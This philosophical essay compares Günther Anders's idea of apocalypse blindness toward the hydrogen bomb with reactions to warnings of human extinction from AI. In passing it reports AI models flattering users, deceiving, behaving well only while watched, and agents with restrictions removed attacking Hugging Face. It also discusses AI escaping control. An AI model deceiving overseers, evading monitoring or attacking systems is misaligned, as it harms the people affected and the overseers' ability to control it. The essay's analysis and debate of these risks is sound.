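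Without such a claim, "blind" is the wrong word for people who saw the danger whenever it was in the news. They paid it little attention for long periods, and did little about it the rest of the time. In 1986 Anders said that the task of imagining the danger was psychologically too large even for him, and that "one cannot perpetually imagine" it.

### Features to look for in later cases

The history of nuclear warnings suggests six features to look for in how people respond to later extinction warnings, including those about AI. None of these features shows that a warning is true, because people can respond to false alarms in the same way.

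- Attention turns to the messenger. After fallout from an American test poisoned Japanese fishermen in 1954, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission claimed that their boat was a covert Soviet vessel.
- Officials appeal to experts. By the 1960s, Boyer writes, a small circle of civilian analysts dominated American nuclear strategy, and they could always retreat to secret data when outsiders argued with them.
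- Opponents accuse the worried of hysteria. The American ambassador in Tokyo described the Japanese reaction to the fishermen's illness as "uncontrolled masochism", although a third of the population signed a petition against testing.
- Public interest does not become policy. In 1960, 72 percent of Americans told Gallup that they favored a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters, but Congress never passed one.
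- Governments reach limited agreements later. The 1963 treaty moved tests underground without stopping the arms race. Wittner thinks that public criticism influenced governments more than their leaders cared to admit.
- Some of those who warn become more radical when they see no results, as Anders did in his eighties. Others move on, as many American antinuclear activists did when the Vietnam War gave them something more immediate to oppose.

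## The view that AI warnings repeat his diagnosis

Robert Bellafiore, editor-in-chief at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, begins his 2026 essay in Compact with Claude Eatherly. Eatherly's task over Hiroshima hardly differed from those of his earlier flights, but it helped to kill 70,000 people. Bellafiore takes Anders's main question to be how such routine work could contribute to an unprecedented catastrophe. He thinks the question has returned now that employees of the leading AI companies "tell us that the machines they are building pose an existential threat to humanity". He writes that most observers find the contrast "jarring to the point of absurdity", but that Anders would not have been surprised.

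Bellafiore attributes the contrast to the Promethean gap, which he says leads people to respond to an enormous deed with cold calculation instead of horror. He adds that optimists often admit a new technology looks frightening but promise that everyone will get used to it. According to Bellafiore, Anders found this the most frightening prospect of all, because people can get used to anything and sleepwalk into disaster.

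Two other essays on the new translation make the same comparison more briefly. A review in Public Discourse argues that the people driving new technology are outpacing any moral vision that might direct them. Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* finds the gap as stark now as in the 1950s, with AI in place of the bomb and television. All three writers start from Anders and look for present-day examples, so their agreement is weak evidence that he was right.

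### Hecker on existential-risk research

The most thorough comparison predates both these essays and today's AI systems. Hecker (2018), in the Cambridge doctoral dissertation *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, reads existential-risk research through Heidegger, Arendt and Anders. Nick Bostrom introduced this field in the early 2000s to study dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its members believed they were almost alone in studying the subject. In 2009 Bostrom counted only three serious books and one major paper on it in recent years, although Anders had published his essay on the bomb more than half a century earlier. Hecker argues that Anders and Arendt had observed the same change as the risk researchers, who ask how mankind can survive, but also wanted to know how living with the power to end mankind affects people.

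Hecker thinks the two groups' views are closest on AI. Risk researchers usually treat technology as a neutral tool that becomes dangerous through malice or mistakes. Anders disagreed, writing that technology had become the subject of history and that people merely accompany it. A superintelligence cannot be a neutral tool either, because it would act on its own. Hecker compares two descriptions of indifference. Anders wrote that if the bomb could speak, it would say that it is all the same whether the world exists or not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, wrote that a superintelligence would neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

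Anders and Yudkowsky were making different kinds of claim, despite the striking likeness. A bomb has no aims, so calling it indifferent is a figurative way of describing how its owners treat everyone in range. Anders thought that no improvement to the bomb could change what it was. Yudkowsky was predicting how a machine would behave, and engineers could in principle prove him wrong by building one with better aims.

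They also disagree about how the danger could end. Anders held that mankind had entered its last age, which people can prolong but never leave. Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped that a well-made superintelligence would end the dangerous period, because it would handle pandemics, asteroids and new weapons better than people do. Hecker compares this to a wish for an artificial Atlas who would take the world off our shoulders. The wish gives people a reason to keep building something they fear. The makers of the hydrogen bomb had no such reason, because although some of them believed it would keep the peace, nobody expected it to abolish the risk of nuclear war.

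Hecker also objects to the common claim that ethics or law must catch up with technology. Sociologists of the 1950s called this problem "cultural lag", and Arendt dismissed the idea as a red herring. She argued that scientists' understanding has the same limits as everyone else's, so there is no better-informed group for the rest to catch up with. This fits Anders's view that presidents and miners are equally unable to picture the end. But Hecker goes too far in calling the gap permanent, since Anders wrote his commandments in the hope that people could narrow it.

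### The parallels one by one

**Capability and imagination.** Every writer mentioned so far draws this parallel, but it treats two different problems as one. By 1956 people knew roughly what a hydrogen bomb would do but could not picture or feel it. Nobody knows in any detail what a superintelligence would do, because people cannot work out the plans of something much cleverer than they are. Research might reduce that ignorance, but Anders was describing a failure that remains even when people know the facts. His diagnosis fits the end result of an AI catastrophe, a world without people, which is as hard to imagine now as it was in 1956, but not the common complaint that AI is developing too fast for anyone to follow.

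**Divided responsibility.** Bellafiore also draws this parallel, comparing the pilot and Eichmann with an engineer who might deploy an AI model that turns against its creator. AI development does divide the labor among a team that gathers data, another that trains the model, a third that tests it, and a manager who decides on its release. AI even adds a step to mediality, because the machine would perform the final act without anyone having ordered it. However, many people at these companies know well what the finished product is supposed to be. They resemble the physicists, whom Anders exempted from the general calm, more than the workers who machined a bomb casing. Given mediality, one would expect alarm from the laboratories and calm from the firms that supply their electricity.

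**Experiments outside the laboratory.** In the commandments, Anders refuses to call hydrogen bomb tests experiments because their effects enter the world and stay there. One can infer a parallel with AI, because companies learn how their systems behave partly by releasing them, which makes the public part of the test. Hecker supplies a related argument from Arendt, who thought that modern technology starts processes in nature that nobody can foresee, so more power over nature can mean less control over the future. The parallel is weak for ordinary faults, because a company can withdraw a bad chatbot, while nobody could recall the fallout that killed Kuboyama. It is strong only for a system that could prevent its own withdrawal, so it will do little to persuade someone who doubts that AI could escape control.

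**Deference to specialists.** A review in Public Discourse reports that a friend of the reviewer attended a two-day meeting on technology and human nature. The technologists spoke on the first day and had left by the second, when the religious leaders and philosophers were to speak. This secondhand story comes close to Anders's complaint, but he objected to citizens who leave the fear to experts, and the story is about experts who would not listen. Applying his complaint to AI is again an inference. His reply to Adenauer applies easily to AI, since nobody has special competence to decide whether everyone should run a risk. Arendt worried that citizens cannot debate what nobody can put into everyday language. Her worry may apply better to AI than to the bomb, because developers often cannot say why a trained system gave a particular answer, whereas physicists could explain to one another why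 a bomb exploded.

**Knowledge that people cannot unlearn.** Bellafiore calls the existence of the bomb a brute fact, adds that the same may now be true of AI, and concludes that people can only enlarge their moral imagination. This extends Anders's argument that the blueprints would survive even if the bombs were destroyed. The argument is even stronger for existing AI systems, because the finished product is itself a file that people can copy. But it does not yet apply to superintelligence, because nobody knows how to build it. Governments could still try to keep anyone from finding out, an option that no longer existed for the hydrogen bomb when Anders wrote. Bellafiore doesn't consider this option, so his conclusion doesn't follow for the AI systems that worry people most.

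### Yudkowsky's route to a similar diagnosis

At least one founder of AI safety arrived at something like apocalypse blindness from experimental psychology. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for a book that appeared in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) starts by observing that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. He concludes that if somebody does, it will "probably be by mistake". Anders meant the same kind of culprit by the guiltlessly guilty.

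Yudkowsky then explains why people would fail to see the mistake coming. He cites research on flood plains, where residents treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Since mankind has never gone extinct, he expects people to underestimate that risk in the same way. He is even closer to Anders when he discusses large numbers of deaths. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but could discuss a hundred million deaths with detachment, because he could not scale up his feeling for one man. Yudkowsky attributes this to the brain, which is physically unable to produce a thousand times the grief of one funeral.

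Yudkowsky also noticed that extinction seems to put people into a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules, in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive. Anders had met the same attitude and, in a passage that Compact quotes, summed it up as "The bomb is OK because there is no point to us anyway". Neither man measured how common it is. Yudkowsky presents it as a personal observation, unlike the experimental results in the rest of his chapter.

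Yudkowsky relies on psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky when he discusses imagination and large numbers, and does not cite Anders. Hecker and Bellafiore do cite Anders on AI, but they came to the subject from political theory and public policy. The agreement between two such different traditions is some evidence that they are right, though weaker than if they were fully independent. Szent-Györgyi was talking about the destruction of cities in a nuclear war, so part of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from the same fear that occupied Anders.

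Anders and Yudkowsky recommend different remedies. Yudkowsky describes errors of judgment, and someone who knows about an error can correct for it in their reasoning without feeling anything new. His own history supports this. He recalls that he once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and that it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits but had also come to think that the most powerful technologies carried the most difficult risks. He reached this view by analysis, without the violent stretching of imagination and feeling that Anders prescribed.

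The chapter also gives a reason to be careful with Anders's prescription. Adding details to a story can only make it less probable, but people often find the detailed version more convincing. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between Washington and Moscow was, and another group how likely the same break was together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. A reader who practices moral fantasy by picturing an AI catastrophe scene by scene may therefore come to feel its weight properly but also overestimate its probability, whereas Anders worried only about too little fear.

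### Builders who warn and go on building

The pilot with the unpaid refrigerator, whom Anders found alarming, was not thinking about the bomb at all, whereas AI executives talk publicly about the danger of their technology. Fortune (2023) reported that in the months before July 2023, executives and safety researchers were offering estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a large-scale catastrophe. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, and their companies went on developing more capable systems.

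If AI developers who warn of extinction mean what they say, the simplest reading is that they are not blind to the danger. Anders found hardly any fear of the bomb, but these developers express fear unprompted, in workplaces where mediality should have suppressed it. They may carry on because they have weighed the danger against the diseases AI could cure, or because they share the hope that superintelligence will remove other threats. Jonas would have told them that nobody may stake the existence of mankind on such a hope, but he would have been accusing them of recklessness, which is compatible with seeing the danger.

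Anders's defenders can answer that he never accused people of lacking knowledge. Dawsey quotes Anders's list of gaps from the 2025 translation, including one "between knowledge and conscience", and his claim that nobody is immune, whatever their rank. A probability is the sort of knowledge he distrusted. A 10 percent chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than ten times the toll of the Second World War. Anders would say that an executive who can state that percentage in an interview and then go on to a product meeting has not grasped it.

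A fable from *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* seems to fit this reading. As e-flux's *Unworldliness* retells it, an evil gnome cures a blind man by making him blind to his own blindness. Anders was writing about people surrounded by broadcast images, but the fable could also describe someone who mistakes the sentence "this could kill everyone" for an understanding of it. Another sign comes from an essay in Political Theology Network, which says that technology leaders are building bunkers on islands to survive a cataclysm they are helping to cause. The essay names no one, and the bunkers are weaker evidence than it suggests. They would be useless against a superintelligence that took everything apart for its atoms, so their owners may be expecting a smaller disaster, such as a war or a pandemic, or they may have imagined their own survival but never the end of everyone.

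This defense makes the diagnosis impossible to refute. If people who say nothing and people who give warnings are both blind, no behavior could show that someone is not. Anders's reading of the Hiroshima airmen had the same fault. His defenders need to say what an AI developer who had truly imagined human extinction would do differently, and the obvious answer is that such a developer would stop building AI.

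But people might see the danger clearly, want to stop, and still have no good way to do it. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that Anders blames technology for what capital and competition may cause. In the 1956 book Anders called it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Leaving out competition matters a great deal for AI. Suppose two companies each believe that the chance of extinction is 10 percent if both continue, 9 percent if only one stops, and zero if both stop. A company that stops alone gives up its business and removes only a tenth of the danger. If it considers itself more careful than its rival, it may even think that stopping would make things worse. Its staff could imagine the catastrophe as vividly as Noah did and still keep working on AI. The companies would need an enforceable agreement to stop, and exercises in moral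 fantasy could not replace it.

This explanation is the most plausible of the three for companies, but it excuses them less than it seems to. In the example, a company that stopped alone would remove a tenth of the risk, which is one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who finds that too little to give up a business for is behaving much as Anders described. Competition is a full excuse only if stopping alone would achieve nothing or do harm, and people with a lot of money at stake have a strong motive to believe this. Anders would also have recognized the argument that somebody else will do it anyway. A company that makes this argument is describing itself as a cog, and Anders told Kennedy that there is no such thing as merely co-acting.

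Competition may also cause blindness. Anders's principle was that what I cannot do does not concern me. If he is right, people who believe they cannot stop the race will eventually stop taking in where it leads. Competition and blindness would then explain the behavior of the same people at different times.

The open warnings refute a strong version of Anders's diagnosis, that people inside the apparatus cannot conceive of the danger or fear it. They are consistent with the weaker claim that people can know about a danger without being able to imagine or feel it. But they don't confirm that claim, because people who were knowingly gambling, or who were trapped by competition, would give the same warnings and do the same work.

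### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of whether a company continues only because of competition is to see if it slows down once it has a long lead or can verify that its competitors have stopped. The American atomic bomb project is a rough precedent. Many scientists joined it because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and carried out its first test in July. The war with Japan was still going on, so this is not clean evidence, but it suggests that work started because of a race can continue for other reasons.

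Companies' requests to governments are also informative, but only if granting them would burden the companies. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. If it feels trapped by competition, it should welcome specific, enforceable limits that bind its rivals equally, even expensive ones. If it praises regulation in speeches but lobbies against each particular bill, competition is probably not its main reason for continuing.

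Someone who understands the risk and gambles anyway should be able to say in advance how high it would have to be before he stopped, and then stop at that level. Someone who does not grasp what the estimate means would work the same way at 2 percent as at 20. This test works only where people are free to act on their estimates. A company trapped by competition might also ignore a rising estimate, so choices that rivals do not force, such as how much of its spare money goes to safety research, are better evidence.

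None of these tests isolates imagination, the distinctive part of Anders's diagnosis. A test that did would vary how vividly people picture the outcome while holding their information, pay and competitors constant. Researchers could ask half of a group of AI engineers to spend several hours working out what an extinction would mean for particular people they know, give the other half the same facts as statistics, and later compare which projects each half agreed to work on. If the first half turned down more of the dangerous projects, a failure of imagination had been helping to keep engineers on such projects. Resignations are poorer evidence, because the people who leave may have more savings or better offers than those who stay.

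## The view that the comparison with the bomb fails

Anders believed that people knew about the bomb but could not grasp what they knew. Someone who shrugs at a warning of extinction from AI may simply think the warning is false. "Apocalypse blindness" is then the wrong name for their reaction, because Anders started from a danger that he thought everybody already accepted. Calling them blind also assumes that the danger from AI is real, which they dispute.

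### Evidence in 1956 and now

When Anders published his essay, the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Anybody who doubted what the weapon did could look at photographs or listen to survivors. No AI system has done anything comparable. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, says it expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if somebody builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, but its researchers reach that view by argument.

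The argument requires that superintelligence is achievable, that training gives it the wrong goals, and that its makers lose control. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 12.5 percent chance of all three. At 90 percent per step the result is 73 percent, and at 10 percent it is 0.1 percent. People who arrive at these three figures could have equally good imaginations, and someone who believes the lowest could fully picture the end of mankind without being worried by the risk.

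The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the objection most precisely in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may turn out to be zero. For example, early that year astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war at 10 percent over a decade is mostly uncertain about how events will unfold, which no measurement is likely to settle. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, a catastrophe from misaligned AI is speculative, unlike nuclear war. They add that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude because they rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

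Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. They quote the philosopher David Thorstad, who holds that claims of runaway growth in machine intelligence "should require correspondingly extraordinary evidence". That is a fair standard for believing a claim, but less evidence can justify investigating one, just as a 2 percent chance of an asteroid strike was reason enough to keep measuring. Nobody can test the whole prediction, but the premises on both sides are partly testable, and several that skeptics relied on have already been tested against evidence from 2026.

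### Which doubts have survived 2026

In 2023 Eisikovits called the paper clip scenario science fiction. He argued that AI systems performed specific tasks, were far from being able to plan toward subordinate goals, and lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure to do much damage. In November 2025 El Louadi still described the leading models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a criticism of two well-known extinction warnings from that year.

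The premise that AI only does narrow tasks is out of date. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mathematics is still a favorable case for AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and no similar check exists for running a company or outwitting a government.

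The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport makes the bolder claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligence. In September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said that AI could kill billions of people within a few years, he replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to make superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the hope that AI will design its own successors as a trope from the 1960s.

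The age of the idea proves little, since stories of atomic doom also predated the bomb by decades. Newport's point that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is more serious, but it matters less for AI than it would for a bridge, because developers have repeatedly trained systems to do things that no one knew how to program. Newport says "many, many" key innovations are missing but doesn't name any, so a reader can't check how far away they are. Mukunda's doubt is easier to defend. He grants what AI has achieved but questions whether the trend will continue, because the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more.

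El Louadi tries to show this with figures. He breaks the extinction argument into an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster), superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and looks for evidence of each. He reports that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025. Meanwhile, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But an exam has a maximum score, so gains must shrink as models approach it, even if the models are still improving quickly.

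He also points out that performance has risen smoothly with computing power, without a sudden jump. Smooth progress doesn't guarantee safety, though. The basic argument for extinction requires AI to become far more capable than people, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts for his own reasons that the explosion is the right thing to argue about.

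El Louadi makes a stronger point when he says that no system has improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without people. People disagree about whether one soon will. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not. El Louadi thinks that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make us more skeptical, but those years are very weak evidence, because for most of them no machine came close to doing AI research. He concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out later acceleration.

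On misalignment, he notes that today's models flatter their users, and he takes this as a sign of excessive deference rather than of cold, power-seeking goals. But the flattery also shows that training can miss its target, which is what worries the people he criticizes. Developers wanted helpful answers, trained models on what people approved of, and got some flattery instead. This fault is minor in a chatbot, and it does not show that a more capable system would be dangerous.

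Narayanan and Kapoor rely much less on what AI cannot do. They expect it to become far more advanced, and argue that people will keep control because organizations extend trust in stages. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a consequential job. A system clever enough to behave well only while people are watching would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. Researchers can inspect a model's internals, and companies can limit what it can access.

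Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks mainly in deployment, but an incident in the summer of 2026 caused harm during an experiment. By Newport's account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it removed restrictions from a large number of AI agents and ran them in a poorly contained environment. The agents carried out a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, the attacks were noticeable and far from catastrophic, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to surface.

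They also predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions could be proved wrong. The best forecasting systems are already roughly level with professionals, so it would not take much more progress to refute the first.

Eisikovits's account of the danger has aged better than his account of the technology. He thinks AI threatens people's capacity for judgment, because those who let algorithms decide whom to hire or what to watch get less practice at deciding. Recommendation systems also take away chance encounters, and students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think. This is close to Anders, who complained in 1956 that people were handing their responsibility to computing machines. But this danger doesn't rule out extinction, and people who had lost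 the habit of judging for themselves would be worse at noticing a system slipping out of their control.

### How AI differs from a bomb

Suppose the danger is real. Anders's analysis might still fit it badly, because AI lacks several features of the bomb that he relied on.

Hydrogen bombs did nothing for anyone's daily life, so Anders could ask people to renounce them without giving up anything they used. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. People who renounced AI would lose useful tools and perhaps medical treatments, so someone who refuses may have weighed those losses rather than failed to see the danger. Anders's argument that the bomb cannot be a means also does not apply to AI, which is a means to many ends. But AI's benefits give people a motive not to look too closely at the danger, and the bomb gave no such motive to anyone outside the arms industry and the military.

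Anders also wanted to reach the person at the button, who might refuse to press it if he could picture the victims. An AI system that had escaped control would not need anyone to press a button. Moral fantasy could help only earlier, when people decide whether to build or release the system. At that stage they have no target and no particular victims to imagine.

Companies build most of the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, because regulation has often stopped companies from competing at the expense of safety, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license. They think the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI is nuclear power, which never had an arms race because each country suffered from its own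 accidents. They leave military AI out of their analysis. But safety is good for business when accidents are survivable and easy to trace. They concede that markets and regulators did much worse with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. If an accident caused human extinction, no one would be left to learn from it.

AI also has no equivalent of Hiroshima. The United States first used the atomic bomb in war on August 6, 1945, but companies release one AI model after another and connect them to more of the economy, so no single day stands out as the moment of use. Skeptics can reasonably say that they therefore lack the proof of danger that Anders's readers had. Those who warn of extinction can say that the lack of such a day makes the danger easier to miss. If they are right, people miss it for a different reason from the one Anders gave. He thought nuclear war was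 too large to take in, while an AI catastrophe might approach too gradually to notice.

### Nuclear extinction was also an inference

The contrast between a proven weapon and a theoretical danger is less sharp than it looks. Hiroshima proved only that one bomb could destroy a city, whereas Anders's essay depends on the much larger claim that a war could kill everyone.

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) describes how the case for nuclear doom kept changing. At first people imagined that the explosions themselves would end civilization. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard pointed out that bombs could use cobalt to spread long-lasting radioactivity, but nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor argues that weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s scientists proposed nuclear winter, in which soot from burning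 cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks the sun for years and causes famine. Landau-Taylor thinks later fires have undermined the models behind this theory, because smoke from the Gulf War oil fires in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied.

He is a skeptic, and some climate scientists still expect a large nuclear war to cause famines that kill billions. But even that would fall short of extinction. The theory of nuclear winter came nearly 30 years after Anders's essay, so he cannot have relied on it. Anders was right that a war with hydrogen bombs would be an unimaginable disaster, but he was more confident that it could kill all of mankind than the evidence of 1956 allowed.

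Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore does not separate the two cases as clearly as they suggest. By their own definition, nuclear extinction is a speculative risk, although nuclear war is not. How long soot stays in the stratosphere is a fact about the world, and it may turn out that no war with existing arsenals could kill everyone. Anders started from something people had seen and inferred the rest. People who warn about AI do the same, but they have to infer more because nuclear bombs existed when he wrote and superintelligence does not exist now. Anyone who defends the comparison this way should also accept that AI warnings may repeat Anders's overstatement as well as his insight.

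Landau-Taylor sees the same leap in every prediction of technological apocalypse since the First World War, from the claim that something could destroy us in principle to the claim that it will happen soon. In his view, the AI movement's main addition to old stories about robot uprisings is the claim that one will happen soon. This pattern is a good reason to ask for each missing step in the argument, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will be harmless, because past false alarms about famine and fallout are little evidence of how a different technology works.

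People who warn about AI also reply that we cannot wait for a demonstration of a danger that can be shown only by happening. This is true, but on its own it would justify far too much. Landau-Taylor's list of lesser-known apocalypses includes self-replicating nanomachines and exotic disasters from particle accelerators, and waiting cannot show that those are impossible either.

Before the test of July 1945, the physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. They could rule out the disaster without risking it because they had a theory they could use to work out how much energy the reaction would lose. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a system far more capable than themselves would do. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat the lack of a precise model as a reason to distrust estimates of doom,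 but it is an equally good reason to distrust assurances of safety.

### When the charge of blindness is fair

Anders's admirers could still treat disbelief in the warnings as a symptom of apocalypse blindness. Some doubters probably do look for arguments against the warnings because they find human extinction unthinkable. But if every objection is taken as a sign of blindness, nobody can correct a warning that is mistaken.

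The charge also fits poorly with Anders's advice that nobody should leave the survival of mankind to specialists. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), complains that the public assumes the people who make AI must know best. A layperson who studies the case that AI threatens human extinction and rejects it has followed Anders's advice, even if they are wrong.

Skeptics can be just as hard to argue with. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. In a footnote, however, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which their opponents could then cite as evidence against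 them.

I think the charge of blindness is fair against someone who accepts that the danger is substantial and could do something about it, but doesn't let it affect any decision. Someone who can do nothing may have good reason to be calm. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger deserves the charge only if their disbelief has stopped responding to evidence, so that they give a reason, see it fail, and remain exactly as confident without finding another. Changing one's reasons is not enough to justify the charge, since it would then also apply to the people who moved from blast to fallout to nuclear winter.

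By this standard, Eisikovits was not blind in 2023, when AI systems were poor at planning. Someone who repeats his claim today without checking it has a weaker defense. El Louadi says he would reconsider if researchers produced concrete, replicable evidence of the required capabilities and failures. Newport names nothing that would change his mind about superintelligence, which is a fault in his argument. But he thinks the laboratories are already reckless enough to cause serious cyberattacks, and he wants outsiders to intervene before they do more harm.

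## The view that AI extinction talk is a symptom

A warning that AI will outclass and replace mankind also praises AI, so some critics treat such warnings mainly as evidence about the people who give them. Anders's essay on Promethean shame, the first in his 1956 book, provides a theory for this reading, though many of these critics don't draw on him.

### Ashamed of having been born

The essay begins with diary entries from March 1942 about an exhibition in California, where Anders's companion, whom he calls T., hid his hands. T. also lowered his eyes whenever a complicated machine started up, and did not speak again until long after they had left. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T.'s clumsy body came from the blind and old-fashioned process of procreation.

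Anders's clearest example is an American air force instructor who told his cadets that a human being was a "faulty construction" for the tasks ahead. Engineers rebuild aircraft all the time, but the pilot still has the body of a cave dweller, which limits how high the aircraft can fly. Anders calls people the saboteurs of their own achievements. Some try to overcome these limits through what was then called human engineering, training in centrifuges and low-pressure chambers until they can endure what the machine requires.

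Anders rejects the objection that people should be proud of machines they have built, because "we" did not build them. At most a small minority of researchers, inventors and experts could say they did, and anyone else who sees a computing machine at work whispers, "My God, what it can do!" He compares this to idolatry as Augustine described it, the worship of a created thing in place of its creator. Here the creators are human, so people who revere the machine deny themselves the honor they are due.

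On this reading, someone who expects a machine to surpass people at everything and then get rid of them has accepted the instructor's standard. That may be true of some talk about AI, but it fits the extinction warnings badly. The best-known warnings come from AI researchers, who belong to the one group Anders thought might be entitled to pride. And someone ashamed of being human should welcome a better successor, but the people who warn of extinction want to prevent humans from being replaced.

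A defender of this reading can answer that researchers don't fully understand the systems they train, so the systems may seem alien even to them, and that awe often includes dread. Anders adds that people hide their shame, sometimes behind brazen behavior, so an observer usually has to infer it. But the diagnosis fits almost anyone if welcoming the machine, fearing it and boasting about it can all be signs of shame.

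### Adapting to the machine, or merging with it

Elke Schwarz, a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University of London, thinks people are already making themselves obsolete. In *Technological Totalitarianism*, a 2026 essay on the new translation published by the Political Theology Network, she applies Promethean shame to everyday uses of AI such as summarizing texts, sorting job applicants, giving therapy, drafting laws and making life-and-death decisions. People cannot match the speed or scale of these systems. If they adopt those standards for themselves, they will come to see themselves as the weakest link, and the human ability to take responsibility for an action will look archaic. Schwarz calls this obsolescence philosophical because the people are still there. She also suggests that shame may have made people want to build a thinking machine.

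Schwarz gives good examples of people handing work to AI, but they do not yet show that people feel shame. A lawyer may use AI to summarize a contract because it is cheap, without thinking any less of lawyers. The stronger claim about shame would need evidence that people who work with AI come to judge themselves and their colleagues by what AI does well. Schwarz also does not discuss warnings of extinction, so she cannot simply be counted as a critic of them.

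In Compact, Bellafiore applies Promethean shame to people who want to merge with machines. Anders remarked that mass-produced objects have a kind of immortality, because an identical copy can replace any that breaks. Bellafiore reads him as saying that people are ashamed of having no spare copies. Fusing with AI, as some futurists promise, would end the shame by abolishing the difference between people and machines. But Bellafiore writes that "Humanity must debase itself totally in order to escape its debasement," because people first have to build ever better machines, which humiliate them more and more.

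He also points out that cloning, embryo screening and life extension now make some human limits look optional, whereas for Anders in 1956 shame concerned something a person could not help or change. A person can now try to act on the shame instead of only hiding it. This is a shrewd account of why somebody might want to build a successor to mankind, but it does not explain why somebody would warn against one. Bellafiore does not use it that way, because he takes the laboratories' warnings as a sign that Anders was right about the danger.

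Of the works that cite Anders, Spiegel's *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest to using his ideas against the warnings. Spiegel thinks people overestimate the danger that an armed, autonomous AI will wipe out the human race, and she connects this fear with their anxiety about becoming obsolete. She says they badly underestimate the damage existing algorithms do to privacy, and the harm from deepfakes and social scoring.

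### The apocalyptic script

Ruby Thelot makes a similar argument, without mentioning Anders, in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot compares AI forecasts with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end and finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, the trial is mass unemployment, the Antichrist is a deceptive superintelligence, and the savior is the researcher who works out how to give it the right goals. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

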